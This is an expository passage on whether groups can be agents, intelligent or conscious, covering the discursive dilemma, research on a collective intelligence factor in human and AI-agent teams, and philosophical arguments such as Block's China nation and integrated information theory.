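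A group therefore has to give something up. It can vote only on the premises, which breaks systematicity, or let a chairperson settle inconsistencies, which breaks anonymity. It can also require very large majorities, which leaves many questions open. Discussion may also bring members' views closer together. If an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it, majority voting gives consistent results, because the group always agrees with the person in the middle.

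Voting only on the premises gives members a new reason to be dishonest. If Judge 1 cares mainly about the verdict, he can claim that there was no valid contract. The majority then rejects that premise, and the defendant wins, as Judge 1 wanted.

Brains seem to avoid this dilemma because they don't meet its conditions. Neurons have different connection weights, so they don't all have equal influence, and there is no reason for the brain to treat every question the same way. A single neuron also has no complete set of opinions.

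### Is such a group an agent?

A group agent is a group that forms its own judgements and aims and acts on them coherently. In *Group Agency* (2011), the same two philosophers argued that groups which overcome the discursive dilemma can be agents in this sense. To pursue an aim over time, a group has to keep its judgements consistent. A political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defence spending in June has to take both promises into account when it considers other spending in September. This consistency sometimes commits a group to a view that most of its members reject. The employee-owned company can end up committed to a safety device that none of its owners would have chosen, so asking each owner about the purchase wouldn't reveal the company's view.

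The philosopher Kirk Ludwig argues in *From Plural to Institutional Agency* (2017) that only individual people are agents, even when they act through institutions. On this view, "the court found the defendant liable" describes what several people did in roles that they and others accept. The impossibility theorem doesn't refute this, because anyone who knows how the employees voted on the premises and which procedure they used can work out the result. A spreadsheet could apply the same procedure, and few people would call it an agent.

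The case for group agency is stronger when a group notices that its commitments conflict and decides which to revise, because no simple formula determines that choice. People still do the noticing and deciding, but Huebner's reply about the parts of a brain applies here too. A more useful test is whether the group's commitments predict its behaviour better than its current members' opinions do. If a company keeps a promise after replacing every director who supported the promise, that is some evidence for treating the company as an agent, though an agent in this sense need not be conscious. The evidence is weaker if the new directors keep the promise only because they fear a lawsuit.

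### Bringing members' interests together

Groups can make members behave more like cells by changing what they gain from contributing. In the group of four, a £3 reward for doing the job raises a member's return from £7.50 to £10.50, which covers the cost. Olson noted that trade unions attract people with benefits, such as insurance, that only members can get.

Making individual contributions visible also helps. FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)* explains that people put in less effort when they think others won't notice their contribution or don't need it. In experiments that Williams, Harkins and Latané published in 1981, people stopped loafing in groups when they believed the equipment was measuring each of them separately.

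Concern for other people can discourage free-riding, as shared genes do in a body. In the formula for free-riding, r can also stand for how much a person values someone else's gain compared with her own. In the group of four, doing the job becomes worthwhile once r exceeds about 0.11. In very large groups r has to exceed a third, which is a lot of concern to have for strangers. This may be one reason large organisations rely more on pay and rules than small teams do.

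Markets don't depend on such concern, because traders reveal information by trying to profit from it. But traders can still free-ride on each other's research. Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1980 that if prices already reflected everything anyone knew, nobody would have a reason to pay for research, because traders could just look at the price.

Selfish behaviour can also serve an animal group by accident. Pilgrim and colleagues mention animals that form a herd because each tries to hide behind the others, and lookouts that protect the group while watching out for themselves. A homing pigeon that flies with its flock necessarily contributes to the choice of route, whereas a committee member can sit through a meeting without saying anything. The pigeon might still pay less attention to landmarks when it has company.

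### Competition inside the brain

Neurons compete in some ways. The developing nervous system produces many more neurons than it keeps, and those that get too little of certain growth-promoting chemicals die. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that if they closed one of a kitten's eyes early in life, most cells in the visual cortex came to respond only to the other eye. In *Neural Darwinism* (1987), Gerald Edelman based a theory of the brain on selection among groups of neurons.

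A neuron that dies in such competition has the same genes as the cells that survive, and those genes benefit if the brain works better, so this is not a conflict of interest in Bourke's sense. Honeybee scouts similarly oppose each other over nest sites although they all need the swarm to choose well.

In *Breakdown of Will* (2001), the psychiatrist George Ainslie describes a different kind of competition, between what a person wants at different times. Someone may go to bed convinced that an early start is best, set an alarm for six, and switch it off in the morning. Ainslie treats self-control as a kind of bargaining between these competing interests. A brain's cells share genes, which removes most of their reasons to cheat each other, but if Ainslie is right, this doesn't guarantee that the person will want the same thing from one day to the next.

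## Whether groups have a general intelligence

A honeybee swarm can be excellent at choosing nests without being good at anything else, whereas people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on most others. In 1904, the British psychologist Charles Spearman documented this pattern in pupils, who were usually good at other school subjects if they were good at one. He explained it by a general intelligence, or g. If groups had something similar, a manager could use a short test to predict how well a team would do at many kinds of work.

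### Inferring a general ability

Researchers infer g from the correlations between people's test scores. A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that one is no guide to the other. Factor analysis looks for the weighted total of the scores that accounts for as much as possible of the differences between people. If n tests have equal variances and every pair has the same positive correlation r, this first factor accounts for a share of the total variance equal to

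[1 + (n − 1)r]/n

When five tests have an average correlation of 0.28, the first factor accounts for 42 per cent of the variance in scores. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010) report in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* that the first factor in typical intelligence tests accounts for 30 to 50 per cent, and later factors for much less. But the first factor would still account for 20 per cent if the five tests were uncorrelated, and for 33 per cent with three uncorrelated tests, so its share means little without the correlations between the tests.

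Woolley's team applied the same method to groups. They randomly assigned people to 40 groups of three, which worked together for up to five hours. Each group brainstormed, solved visual puzzles, judged a moral problem, planned a shopping trip and typed a text. All ten correlations between these tasks were positive, ranging from 0.12 to 0.50 with an average of 0.28. The first factor, which the researchers called the c factor, accounted for 43 per cent of the variance and the second for only 18 per cent.

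Each group then played draughts against a computer. The groups' c scores from the earlier tasks had a correlation of 0.52 with their results, while their members' average intelligence had a correlation of only 0.18, which was not statistically significant. Squaring the 0.52 shows that c accounted for about 27 per cent of the variation in the groups' results. With only 40 groups, the true correlation between c and the results could plausibly be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.72.

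In a second experiment, with 152 groups of two to five people, the first factor accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in scores across the tasks. This time the final task was to design a building. Scores on it had a correlation of 0.28 with c, which therefore accounted for about 8 per cent of their variation. The members' average intelligence again did not significantly predict a group's score, although intelligence did predict how well 63 people did the same task alone.

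Woolley and colleagues then looked for what distinguished groups with high c scores. Groups scored higher when their members were more socially sensitive (a correlation of 0.26), as measured by the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test, in which people judge what someone is thinking or feeling from a photograph of the eyes. Groups with a larger share of women also scored higher (0.23), mainly because the women did better on the Eyes test. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower (−0.41, among groups whose members wore badges that recorded who spoke). Cohesion, satisfaction and motivation made no clear difference.

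Members' average intelligence had a correlation of 0.15 with c, so social sensitivity seems to matter more, but with samples of this size, each of these correlations is uncertain by about 0.15 in either direction. Random assignment can also hide the effect of ability. If individual IQs have a standard deviation of 15 points, the averages of random groups of three have a standard deviation of about 9, so few groups are much brighter than the others. Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues (2025), in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, note that the Eyes test partly measures vocabulary, so a group's "social sensitivity" may include some verbal ability.

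### Groups that met online

In *‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (LSE Business Review, 2017), Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis report that they found no c factor in groups that worked by text chat. The 324 participants, in 86 groups, brainstormed, chose among alternatives, negotiated a shared plan and did a more complex task that combined all three. The average correlation between tasks was −0.05. A general factor did appear when 91 other people did the same tasks alone, and it had a correlation of 0.32 with a standard intelligence test.

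In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines*, Woolley's team found that the c factor accounted for 49 per cent of the variance in groups that met in person and 41 per cent in groups that communicated only by text. Barlow and Dennis's conclusion that the factor is an ability to work well face to face therefore can't be the whole explanation. The choice of tasks may matter more than the means of communication.

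Barlow and Dennis's results also show why the size of the first factor is a poor test of general intelligence in groups. According to figures compiled in *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), Barlow and Dennis's first factor accounted for 42 per cent of the variance, almost the same as in the 2010 experiments. But they used three tasks, so the first factor had to account for at least 33 per cent, and groups that did well on any one task tended to do slightly worse on the other two.

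### Is it just the members' ability?

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta (2017) found a general factor in three studies with 106 groups, but they attributed it to the members' individual intelligence. Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) report in *High-performing teams* that members' average IQ accounted for around 80 per cent of the differences in group IQ in these studies. Social sensitivity, equal turn-taking and the share of women had no significant effect.

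Bates and Gupta used tasks more like those in ordinary intelligence tests, such as filling in missing letters. One able member can often solve such a problem for the whole group, whereas typing a text together also takes coordination. Both teams' findings could therefore hold for the tasks they used. In Rowe and colleagues' review, the correlation between members' average IQ and c averaged 0.10 in studies by Woolley's team and 0.32 in two independent studies.

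Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed six earlier samples in *The Structure of Group Task Performance* and raised a different objection. They argued that the general intelligence factor explains little of how groups perform on many tasks, including some in the first experiment from 2010.

| Task | Share of the differences between groups that c accounts for |
|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 53% |
| Typing | 48% |
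| Shopping trip | 32% |
| Moral judgement | 13% |
| Brainstorming | 10% |

The average is 31 per cent, which is lower than 43 per cent because the higher figure also includes variation specific to individual tasks. A group's c score barely predicts how well it brainstorms. But Rowe and colleagues point out that g would also fail a strict version of this test. In one sample of 85 people, g accounted for an average of only 30 per cent of the differences in scores on the parts of an intelligence test.

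Credé and Howardson also suspected that some groups were hardly trying, which would make unrelated tasks appear related. Suppose five tasks have nothing in common, but one group in ten makes no effort and scores two standard deviations lower on all of them. The correlation between any two tasks is then about 0.26, nearly the average that Woolley's team found. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) maintain in their reply, *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, that the data don't support this explanation, though they agree that the measures need to improve. Friction between two members on the day of testing could have the same effect as low effort. Researchers have to test the same groups again later to show that c is a lasting property of the group.

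### Two syntheses of the evidence

Two large reviews published in 2021 reached very different conclusions. *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues) reported strong support for a general factor. Rowe and colleagues advised companies, hospitals and schools not to rely on such a factor without better evidence.

| | Riedl and colleagues | Rowe and colleagues |
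|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 22 studies, all by the team itself | 14 studies with 19 samples, 7 of them independent of Woolley's team |
| Groups | 1,356 | 1,359 |
| Average share of the first factor | 44% | 43% |
| Correlations between tasks | Average of 0.27 | 95% of them positive, most below 0.3 |

The two reviews agree that groups that do well on one task tend to do slightly better on others, but they disagree about how much more a general intelligence requires. Rowe and colleagues say c must also predict performance on tasks outside the test, and do so better than the members' own intelligence does.

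Across nine outside tasks and 857 groups, the average correlation between c and performance was 0.26, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.10 to 0.40. The results varied widely from study to study. Members' average intelligence seemed to predict performance less well, with a correlation of only 0.06 in a smaller set of 366 groups, but three earlier meta-analyses had put that correlation at 0.28. So c predicts performance about as well as members' average intelligence did in the earlier research, and nobody knows which would do better if large studies measured both on the same varied tasks.

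Rowe and colleagues estimate that around 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably. A study needs about 114 groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.26. With 40 groups, the chance is only 37 per cent. Small studies can therefore easily miss a real effect, and those that do detect it often exaggerate its size.

The results also depend on who ran the studies. Every attempt by Woolley's team and its collaborators to reproduce the c factor succeeded, while every independent attempt failed at least in part. Riedl and colleagues included only their own studies, about half of them unpublished. Those studies used online tests the team had developed at MIT. Nearly all the studies behind Rowe and colleagues' figure of 0.26 came from the same team, so that figure isn't an independent check either.

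The independent researchers usually chose different tasks, so this pattern doesn't prove that anyone was biased. An outside laboratory could settle much of the question by giving the MIT tests to several hundred groups. If the factor appeared as strongly as before, the earlier failures to find it were probably due to the choice of tasks.

Riedl and colleagues also found that how members worked together best predicted a group's score, followed by individual skill and then by the make-up of the group. Individual skill thus matters more than the 2010 experiments suggested.

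### Later experiments

Rowe and colleagues tested 85 students in 29 groups on two vocabulary tests, visual puzzles, brainstorming and memory for a short film. The average correlation between tasks was 0.26, close to the figure from 2010, but two factors fitted the scores better than one. Vocabulary formed one factor and the other three tasks formed the second. The researchers relate these factors to crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge) and fluid intelligence (reasoning about new problems). However, two of the five tests measured vocabulary, which made a vocabulary factor quite likely. Even the two-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.83 on an index for which 0.95 is a common standard.

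None of the three correlates from 2010 was significant, but with 29 groups, only correlations above about 0.37 would have been. The correlation between social sensitivity and a group's total score was 0.27, almost exactly what Woolley's team had found, so its lack of significance is hardly evidence against their result. The other two correlations were in the opposite direction from 2010, with groups doing slightly better when their members spoke unequally and slightly worse when more of them were women.

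Group scores did not predict how well the groups ranked equipment for surviving on the moon. They correlated at 0.47 with the marks that 30 of the students had received for group assignments at university, but the students' own IQs correlated with those marks nearly as well, at 0.40. The students had presumably done most of these assignments with other partners. If so, the link between group scores and marks came from the individual students.

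Blanchard and colleagues focused on problems with one correct answer because an earlier comparison of experiments had found a general factor only for such tasks. They tested 105 pairs on visual puzzles, arithmetic problems whose obvious answers are wrong, and choosing products by given rules. The three sets of scores fitted a single factor. A fourth test, on Australian geography, hardly correlated with the others, and they left it out. Their title describes the recipe for a successful pair as "equal parts cognitive ability and confidence plus a pinch of social sensitivity". The members' intelligence therefore seems to matter a good deal for problems with one correct answer, as Bates and Gupta had found.

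### Memory, attention and reasoning

In a November 2025 preprint, *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley reanalysed the 22 studies from the 2021 synthesis and found that the c factor could be divided into separate factors for collective memory, attention and reasoning. This model fitted better than the alternatives they tried, especially in established groups, whose members had already had time to get used to working together. They used data from the same 1,356 groups, so the finding doesn't add independent evidence that the c factor exists.

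*Understanding Collective Intelligence* describes the theory behind the three factors. Collective memory includes transactive memory, the members' knowledge of who knows what. Collective attention concerns how members divide and coordinate what they attend to, and collective reasoning concerns how they agree on goals.

Finding three factors is consistent with a general one, because the model is hierarchical, with the three factors related to each other and a general factor above them. Psychologists describe individual intelligence in a similar way, with broad abilities such as fluid reasoning below g. But the three factors make a single c score less informative, because a team that remembers well and reasons badly can have the same score as one with the opposite strengths.

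Factor analysis describes how groups differ from each other, and it can't show what goes on inside any of them. For example, people who run fast also tend to jump well, but the body has no separate organ for athletic ability. A group with its own memory, attention and reasoning sounds much more like a mind than a group with a single test score, but factor analysis can't show that a group contains these separate faculties.

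The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that test scores can correlate without a general ability, g. Suppose people have 100 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random 28 of them. Two tests will then share about 8 abilities on average, and their scores will have a correlation of about 8/28, or 0.28. In a group, the small abilities might include one member's typing speed, another's vocabulary and a third's habit of not interrupting. The c factor could then be a useful predictor without corresponding to any single thing in the group. The same may be true of g, so this doesn't make groups less like individuals, but it does make similar statistics poor evidence of similar mechanisms.

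Neurologists can separate memory from reasoning by studying people with brain damage. Henry Molaison's general intelligence, for example, remained normal after an operation left him unable to form new memories. A comparable experiment on groups would take many established teams and replace one member of each. If the teams then did worse on memory tasks but just as well on reasoning tasks, the two factors would look more like separate working parts. If all their scores fell together, the division into three factors would be less convincing.

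### Groups of AI agents

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a different standard to groups of AI agents. It counts a group as collectively intelligent if the group does better than its best member could alone. This is separate from the c factor, because a group could do equally well on many tasks and still do worse than its best member on all of them.

Li and colleagues ran their tests on MoltBook, a social network with more than two million accounts for agents based on language models. They posted problems from accounts that looked like any other agent's and waited for replies. The hardest problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from many fields. Others were simple sums in which each necessary fact came from a different account. The easiest only asked agents to continue a count.

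| Task | Posts | Posts with replies from other agents | Quality of the replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | 2,158 | 35 | At least one correct answer on 4 posts |
| Sums with scattered facts | 103 | 10 | 11 of 17 correct |
| Counting | 50 | 15 | 6 of 17 correct |

Two of the models commonly used to run these agents answered 7.0 and 15.7 per cent of all the exam questions correctly when the researchers asked them directly. The network answered 0.2 per cent correctly, mainly because most questions received no replies. On the 35 questions that did, the two models got 5 and 7 right and the network got 4, which is too small a difference to prove much. When the researchers judged each discussion as a whole, only 3 reached the right answer, so discussion did not improve the results. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial or irrelevant.

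The discussions might still have contained useful hints. The researchers removed comments that gave an explicit answer and showed the rest to nine models before asking them the same 35 questions. Three models improved, one stayed the same and five got worse. The largest improvement was three more correct answers.

Eleven of the 12 replies that tried to solve one of the sums were correct, so these agents could combine facts from several sources when they tried. Li and colleagues conclude that sparse interaction was the main obstacle. Their experiment shows that a large population doesn't start cooperating by itself, but it provides little evidence about agents organised into teams.

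In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Yubin Kim and colleagues compared single AI agents with several kinds of team, giving them the same tools and similar computing budgets. On financial analysis, which agents can split into separate pieces, teams with a coordinator did about 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse, because communication used up part of the budget and the agents had little to gain from dividing the work.

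The same arrangement of these agents could help greatly with one task and hinder another, so they did not have one level of team ability that carried over from task to task. To look for a c factor among AI agents, researchers would have to give many teams the same varied set of tasks and see whether the teams that did well on some also did well on the rest.

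## Whether a group could be conscious

Even a group that did well at every task might feel nothing. In the sense used here, a being is conscious if there is something it is like to be that being, as the American philosopher Thomas Nagel put it in 1974. Spencer denied that societies have any feeling of their own. But functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do, seems to imply that a group organised like a brain would have feelings. Philosophers have used imaginary groups to test this implication.

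### A computer made of people

Anatoly Dneprov, a Soviet writer trained in physics, published the story "The Game" in 1961. *A Russian Chinese Room story antedating Searle's 1980 discussion* (hardproblem.ru, 2018) includes it in English. In the story, 1,400 young mathematicians at a congress agree to spend a Sunday in a stadium playing a game that nobody explains to them. Each player receives binary numbers from a neighbour, changes them by a fixed rule and passes on the result. After three hours in the heat, a bored student slips away.

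The next day Professor Zarubin tells the players that they acted as the parts of a Ural computer, with the Georgian delegation as its memory. They translated a sentence from Portuguese into Russian, although none of them knows Portuguese. The last word came out as gibberish, apparently because of the student who left.

Zarubin concludes that machines can't think, since the players did the translation without understanding it. A mathematician called Golovin objects that nobody expects a single neuron to have thoughts either. Zarubin replies by asking whether the air was full of "machine superthoughts" that none of the players could know about, which ridicules the objection without answering it. The stadium translated a sentence that no player could translate, so it had at least one ability that its parts lacked. The players' ignorance doesn't show whether the stadium as a whole understood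 the sentence.

### The nation of China

Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), used a similar group to ask about feeling rather than thinking. Functionalists of the time often described a mind by a table that lists what a system does in each state when it receives each input. Block illustrated this with a machine that sells cola for ten cents:

| Coin | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
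| Five cents | Give nothing and go to state 2 | Give a cola and go to state 1 |
| Ten cents | Give a cola and stay in state 1 | Give a cola and five cents, and go to state 1 |

The table doesn't specify what the machine is made of. State 2 is whatever state makes another five cents enough for a cola. Four people could do the machine's job if each followed one of the four entries. On this view, pain is also a state in a table, but a vastly larger table that connects injuries, worries, cries and much else.

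Block then imagined the people of China carrying out the table of one human mind for an hour. Each person has a radio link to an artificial body, and satellites display the current state to everyone. When the state and the signal from the body match a citizen's entry, that citizen sends the required signal and changes the display. In many retellings each person plays a neuron, but in Block's version each follows one entry in the table. The argument runs as follows:

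1. If functionalism is true, being in pain is nothing more than being in a certain state of the table.
2. The nation could be in that state.
3. So if functionalism is true, the nation could be in pain, whatever its citizens felt.
4. It seems that there would be nothing it is like to be the nation.
5. So there is reason to doubt functionalism.

The argument depends heavily on the intuition in step 4, which there are several reasons to distrust. One is the size of the group. *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument* (Sayan, 1987) reports a reply by the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland that an adequate simulation would need at least 10^30,000,000 people. A table needs an entry for every combination of inputs, and 100 million light-sensitive cells that are each on or off have about that many combinations. Nobody can picture such a crowd, so our intuitions about it are weak evidence.

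If each person plays a neuron instead, the system needs only 86 billion people, which is still about ten times the world's population. *Four Challenges to Functionalism* accepts that the story is unrealistic but argues that we can understand it, so it is fair to ask whether the system would have mental states like ours.

The nation would also be extremely slow. A person playing a neuron and reading about 10 bits per second would need 100 seconds to read a thousand on-or-off inputs. If the people imitated the brain in steps of 5 milliseconds, they would need about five and a half hours to reproduce one second of its activity. Someone who watched them all day would see only about four seconds of the nation's mental life, which would help explain why the nation doesn't seem to have one.

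Block replies that speed can't matter in itself. We might meet intelligent creatures who seem almost lifeless until we speed up a film of them, and who can understand us only by slowing down a film of us. This seems right, but it also gives us less reason to trust our first impression of the nation.

A brain wouldn't look conscious to someone inside it either. In 1714 the philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined walking into an enlarged brain as if into a mill and finding only parts pushing one another. Block accepts that grey matter seems no likelier to feel anything than a crowd of little men. But we know brains can be conscious, because we have brains and are conscious. We have no such evidence about the nation. Its cries wouldn't be good evidence of pain, because the fact that its designers built it to imitate a person is enough to explain the cries.

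These points remove a reason for thinking that the nation is conscious, but they don't show that it isn't. A functionalist with good independent reasons for the theory could accept a conscious nation as a surprising consequence. People also differ in how strongly they share Block's intuition. *What is it like to be a group agent?* (List, 2015) mentions one study in which people attributed intentions to groups much more readily than feelings, and another which suggests that the intuition against group feelings varies between cultures.

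Block's nation may also lack inner processes that matter. It responds as a person would, but by looking up entries in a table, whereas a person remembers, compares and pays attention. A functionalist could say that pain depends on these processes, in which case the nation is not a counterexample. Block calls this version of functionalism Psychofunctionalism and objects that it wrongly implies that intelligent aliens with a different psychology would feel nothing. The functionalist's reply is also of little use if the people copy a brain neuron by neuron, because they then copy its inner processes.

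### Conscious beings with conscious parts

The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who helped to found functionalism, had tried to exclude such cases in the 1960s. His rule was, in effect, that a creature can't feel pain if it is made of parts that can each feel pain. His only argument for the rule was that it would avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single creature in pain.

Block points out that a rule against conscious beings having any conscious parts would deny feeling to a person with a conscious parasite. A more careful rule would exclude only conscious parts that play a crucial role in how the whole works. Block challenges this rule by imagining people smaller than electrons, who build tiny spaceships and fly them exactly as our elementary particles move. Their fleets form what seem to be ordinary carbon and oxygen. You settle in their part of the universe, eat the food and breathe the air,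 and after a few years your body consists mainly of these crewed spaceships.

Your brain cells would work just as before, and Block sees no reason to think you would stop feeling pain. If so, conscious parts don't prevent the whole from being conscious. But the example doesn't show that the nation of China would feel anything. The crews change only what your particles are made of, while Block's nation also replaces the workings of the brain with a table.

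### Whether the United States is conscious

Block argued against a theory because it implied that a nation could be conscious, which he found absurd. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, asks whether we should accept this conclusion instead. Materialism is the view that people consist entirely of physical matter, so the way this matter is organised must be what makes us conscious. His argument has four premises, and a materialist can resist each of them.

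Rabbits are conscious, so a group would not have to be very clever to be conscious. The main way to deny that rabbits are conscious is to say that consciousness requires language. But then human babies wouldn't be conscious either, and the United States might still count as conscious, because it issues statements and threats to other countries.

**Intelligent aliens could be conscious even if their bodies were very different from ours.** Schwitzgebel imagines "antheads", which look like woolly mammoths, make good conversation and enjoy Shakespeare. Instead of neurons, they have ten million insects in their heads and humps, none of which knows anything about Shakespeare. A materialist could answer that consciousness requires neurons or something similar, but Schwitzgebel says that philosophers who take this view haven't explained what it is about neurons that matters. Still, every being we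 know to be conscious has neurons, so it is reasonable to be unsure whether antheads are conscious. Someone who is unsure about them should also be unsure about the United States, rather than certain that it feels nothing.

**A conscious being can have gaps between its parts.** An imaginary example is a sea creature whose brain is spread through a thousand detachable limbs, which communicate by light signals. The philosopher Andy Clark has argued that consciousness requires fast, closely synchronised exchange of large amounts of information. This is probably the best reply to the idea that a country could be conscious, because the sea creature could meet the requirement and a country could not. Schwitzgebel objects that the requirement would also exclude planet-sized aliens whose thoughts took hours to cross their brains. But we have no more evidence about such aliens than about countries,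 so it isn't clear why a theory of consciousness has to include them.

**Schwitzgebel argues that the United States has the features that make brains special.** It pursues goals, responds to attacks, watches for asteroids and counts its own population. He also argues that its members exchange enough information. If 300 million people each have 100 million light-sensitive cells, and 1/300 of what those cells register comes from other people, there are 10¹⁴ connections, about as many as in a brain.

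This count is too high, because people take in very little of what reaches their eyes. At 10 bits per second each, the population takes in 3 billion bits per second, not much more than the upper estimate for a single corpus callosum. But a mouse has fewer than 100 million neurons, which at 10 bits per second each would send less than 1 billion bits per second. The amount of information therefore doesn't rule out a conscious country, and the dispute is about how the country uses it.

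David Chalmers, another philosopher, suggested a reply without endorsing it. Perhaps the country's abilities come mostly from its people and only slightly from the connections between them. If two people sat inside a mammoth's hump and steered it by talking to each other, we wouldn't think the mammoth had a mind of its own. Schwitzgebel answers that a rabbit's visual system also does most of the processing needed to spot a snake before it sends signals to the rest of the brain. The comparison is imperfect, because the visual system's ability comes from connections between simple cells, while much of a country's intelligence is in individual people.

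Block's point about imitation suggests another objection. If antheads evolved independently and talked about their pains, the best explanation might be that they had pains. But when Congress declares that Americans hate tyranny, the feelings and political interests of its members are enough to explain the declaration.

François Kammerer defended a more sophisticated version of Putnam's rule in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious* (2015). Schwitzgebel raised objections to it in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* (2016). Schwitzgebel is not sure what the original argument proves. It might show that the United States is conscious, that materialists need better criteria, or that we should distrust any theory that claims to cover every possible mind.

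### Integrated information

Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, gives a criterion for consciousness that excludes ordinary groups. On this theory, a system is more conscious the more strongly its parts affect one another, which is measured by a quantity called Φ (phi).

List illustrates this with a simplified version from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Suppose two units are each on or off, and each copies the other at every step. If we know the state of unit 1 but choose the state of unit 2 at random, unit 1's next state is completely uncertain, which counts as one bit. The same holds in the other direction, so the pair has a Φ of two bits. If each unit instead reversed its own state and ignored the other, Φ would be zero.

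Now suppose two copying pairs don't affect each other. To find Φ for all four units, we look for the division into two parts that cuts the least influence. Separating the pairs cuts no influence, so Φ is zero for the four units together, although it is two bits for each pair. A system therefore can't raise its Φ just by adding parts. Φ is also zero if information flows in only one direction, as it does in Radner's tree of managers, however well the managers add up the figures.

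If the two pairs began to influence each other slightly, the four units together would have a small Φ. Under the theory's exclusion rule, when one system contains another, only the one with the higher Φ is conscious. Each pair would still have a higher Φ than the four units together, so each pair would be very slightly conscious and the group of four would not be conscious.

In *Consciousness* (2015), Tononi and Christof Koch apply the rule to two people in conversation. The pair has some integrated information, but far less than either brain alone, so each person has an experience and the pair has none. For the same reason, they deny that the United States is conscious. The rule would presumably exclude Block's nation too, since each citizen's brain would be more integrated than the network of radios.

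Tononi bases the rule on the idea that every experience has definite borders. For example, you see what is in front of you and not what your neighbour sees. *Exclusion and Underdetermined Qualia* questions whether the rule follows from this. Your experience could have definite borders even if you were also part of something larger that had its own experience.

The rule also has a strange consequence, which Schwitzgebel points out. Suppose a country held an election so large and complicated that the voters together became more integrated than any one brain. When one more postal vote raised the group's integration above that level, every voter would lose consciousness, yet they would all go on talking and behaving as before. No real election comes close to this, but it is hard to believe that one person's consciousness could depend on a stranger's ballot.

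In *Counting Subjects*, Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025) ask whether the number of conscious subjects must always be a definite whole number. If not, we may not always have to choose between calling the members conscious and calling the group conscious.

### Why List thinks groups lack consciousness

List argues that organisations would have very little consciousness even without the exclusion rule, because their Φ is low. Many consist of departments that can work largely independently, so dividing them would remove little of the influence between their parts. Even a board of directors would keep some order if some members began to act at random, because the others would respond sensibly. Most of the information processing also takes place inside individual people. List concludes that an organisation's Φ is far below that of a rat or a mouse.

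Nobody has calculated these values, and calculating them for a brain is far from feasible. But the slowness of speech supports List's conclusion, because separating two people cuts off far less communication than separating the two hemispheres of one brain.

List's argument doesn't require the whole theory to be true, only that nothing can be very conscious without a high Φ. List can therefore accept Aaronson's example of a mathematical system that performs a dull calculation and has a very high Φ, though it would be odd to call it conscious.

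Some evidence supports this weaker claim. When researchers apply a magnetic pulse to the cortex of someone who is awake, the response is widespread and varied. When a person loses consciousness, the response either stays in one place or becomes the same everywhere. These results link integration to consciousness within a human brain, but they do not test the exclusion rule or show whether a very different system could be conscious without such integration.

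Other theories are more favourable to the idea of group consciousness. According to global workspace theory, information becomes conscious when a central exchange makes it available to many specialised parts of the brain. List accepts that an organisation could have such an exchange, but doubts that the theory explains why information in it should feel like anything. The strength of the case against group consciousness therefore depends on how well supported the underlying theory is.

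*What it might be like to be a group agent* (2021) replies that groups could in principle be integrated enough for consciousness, although their experience would probably be very unlike that of their members. List also accepts that groups in science fiction could be this integrated. The two disagree less about real companies than about how much real companies' lack of integration tells us about possible groups.

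### Measuring integration in real groups

Engel and Malone (2018), in *Integrated information as a metric for group interaction*, estimated Φ for real groups, using recordings of 68 groups of four people who had taken a test of collective intelligence either face to face or by text chat. A person counted as "on" while speaking or sending a message and "off" otherwise. For the groups that met in person, they measured how well the pattern of who was speaking predicted the pattern two seconds later, then subtracted what they could predict by treating the group as two separate parts.

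Groups with a higher Φ tended to have higher collective intelligence scores. The correlation was 0.37, so Φ accounted for about 14 per cent of the variation in scores. Leaving out one unusual group lowered the correlation to 0.29. Among 999 Wikipedia articles, higher-quality articles tended to have groups of editors with a higher Φ. In samples of computers sending data over one internet link, Φ rose over six years.

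These results don't show that the better groups were more conscious. The measure leaves out what the members said, so a brilliant discussion and a meaningless one would have the same Φ if people spoke at the same moments. It is also estimated from observed behaviour, whereas the theory requires a full account of how each part affects the others. Finally, the study compares groups with one another, but to apply the exclusion rule, researchers would have to compare each group with its members' brains.

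Φ may correlate with collective intelligence simply because it partly measures how evenly people take part, which Woolley's team had already linked to better performance. In a text chat, only one person is "on" at a time. If four people write equally often, the identity of the next writer carries 2 bits of information. If one of them writes 85 per cent of the messages and the others 5 per cent each, it carries only about 0.85 bits, and Φ can't be higher than that. Engel and Malone say that researchers still need to compare Φ with simpler measures, including how evenly people take part. They also write that, according to the neuroscientists who proposed it, the kind of complexity they measured is "necessary (but not sufficient)" for consciousness.

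### Awareness, agency and feeling

A group can process information and act as an agent whether or not it is conscious. List separates experience from awareness, which means having information available to guide what one does. An organisation can be aware of a scandal, for instance, if it holds a view about what happened and changes its rules as a result. List compares a university on holiday to a sleeping animal because it stops responding to ordinary messages but "wakes up" in an emergency, though it need not feel anything to do so.

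Some philosophers, including Matthew Baddorf, argue that nothing has a mind unless it is conscious. Baddorf concludes that groups can't be accountable in one important moral sense. On this view, a company's plans and promises are not really mental states, even if we can use them to predict its behaviour very well. The disagreement is partly about what the word "mind" should cover, but it also affects whom we can reasonably blame.

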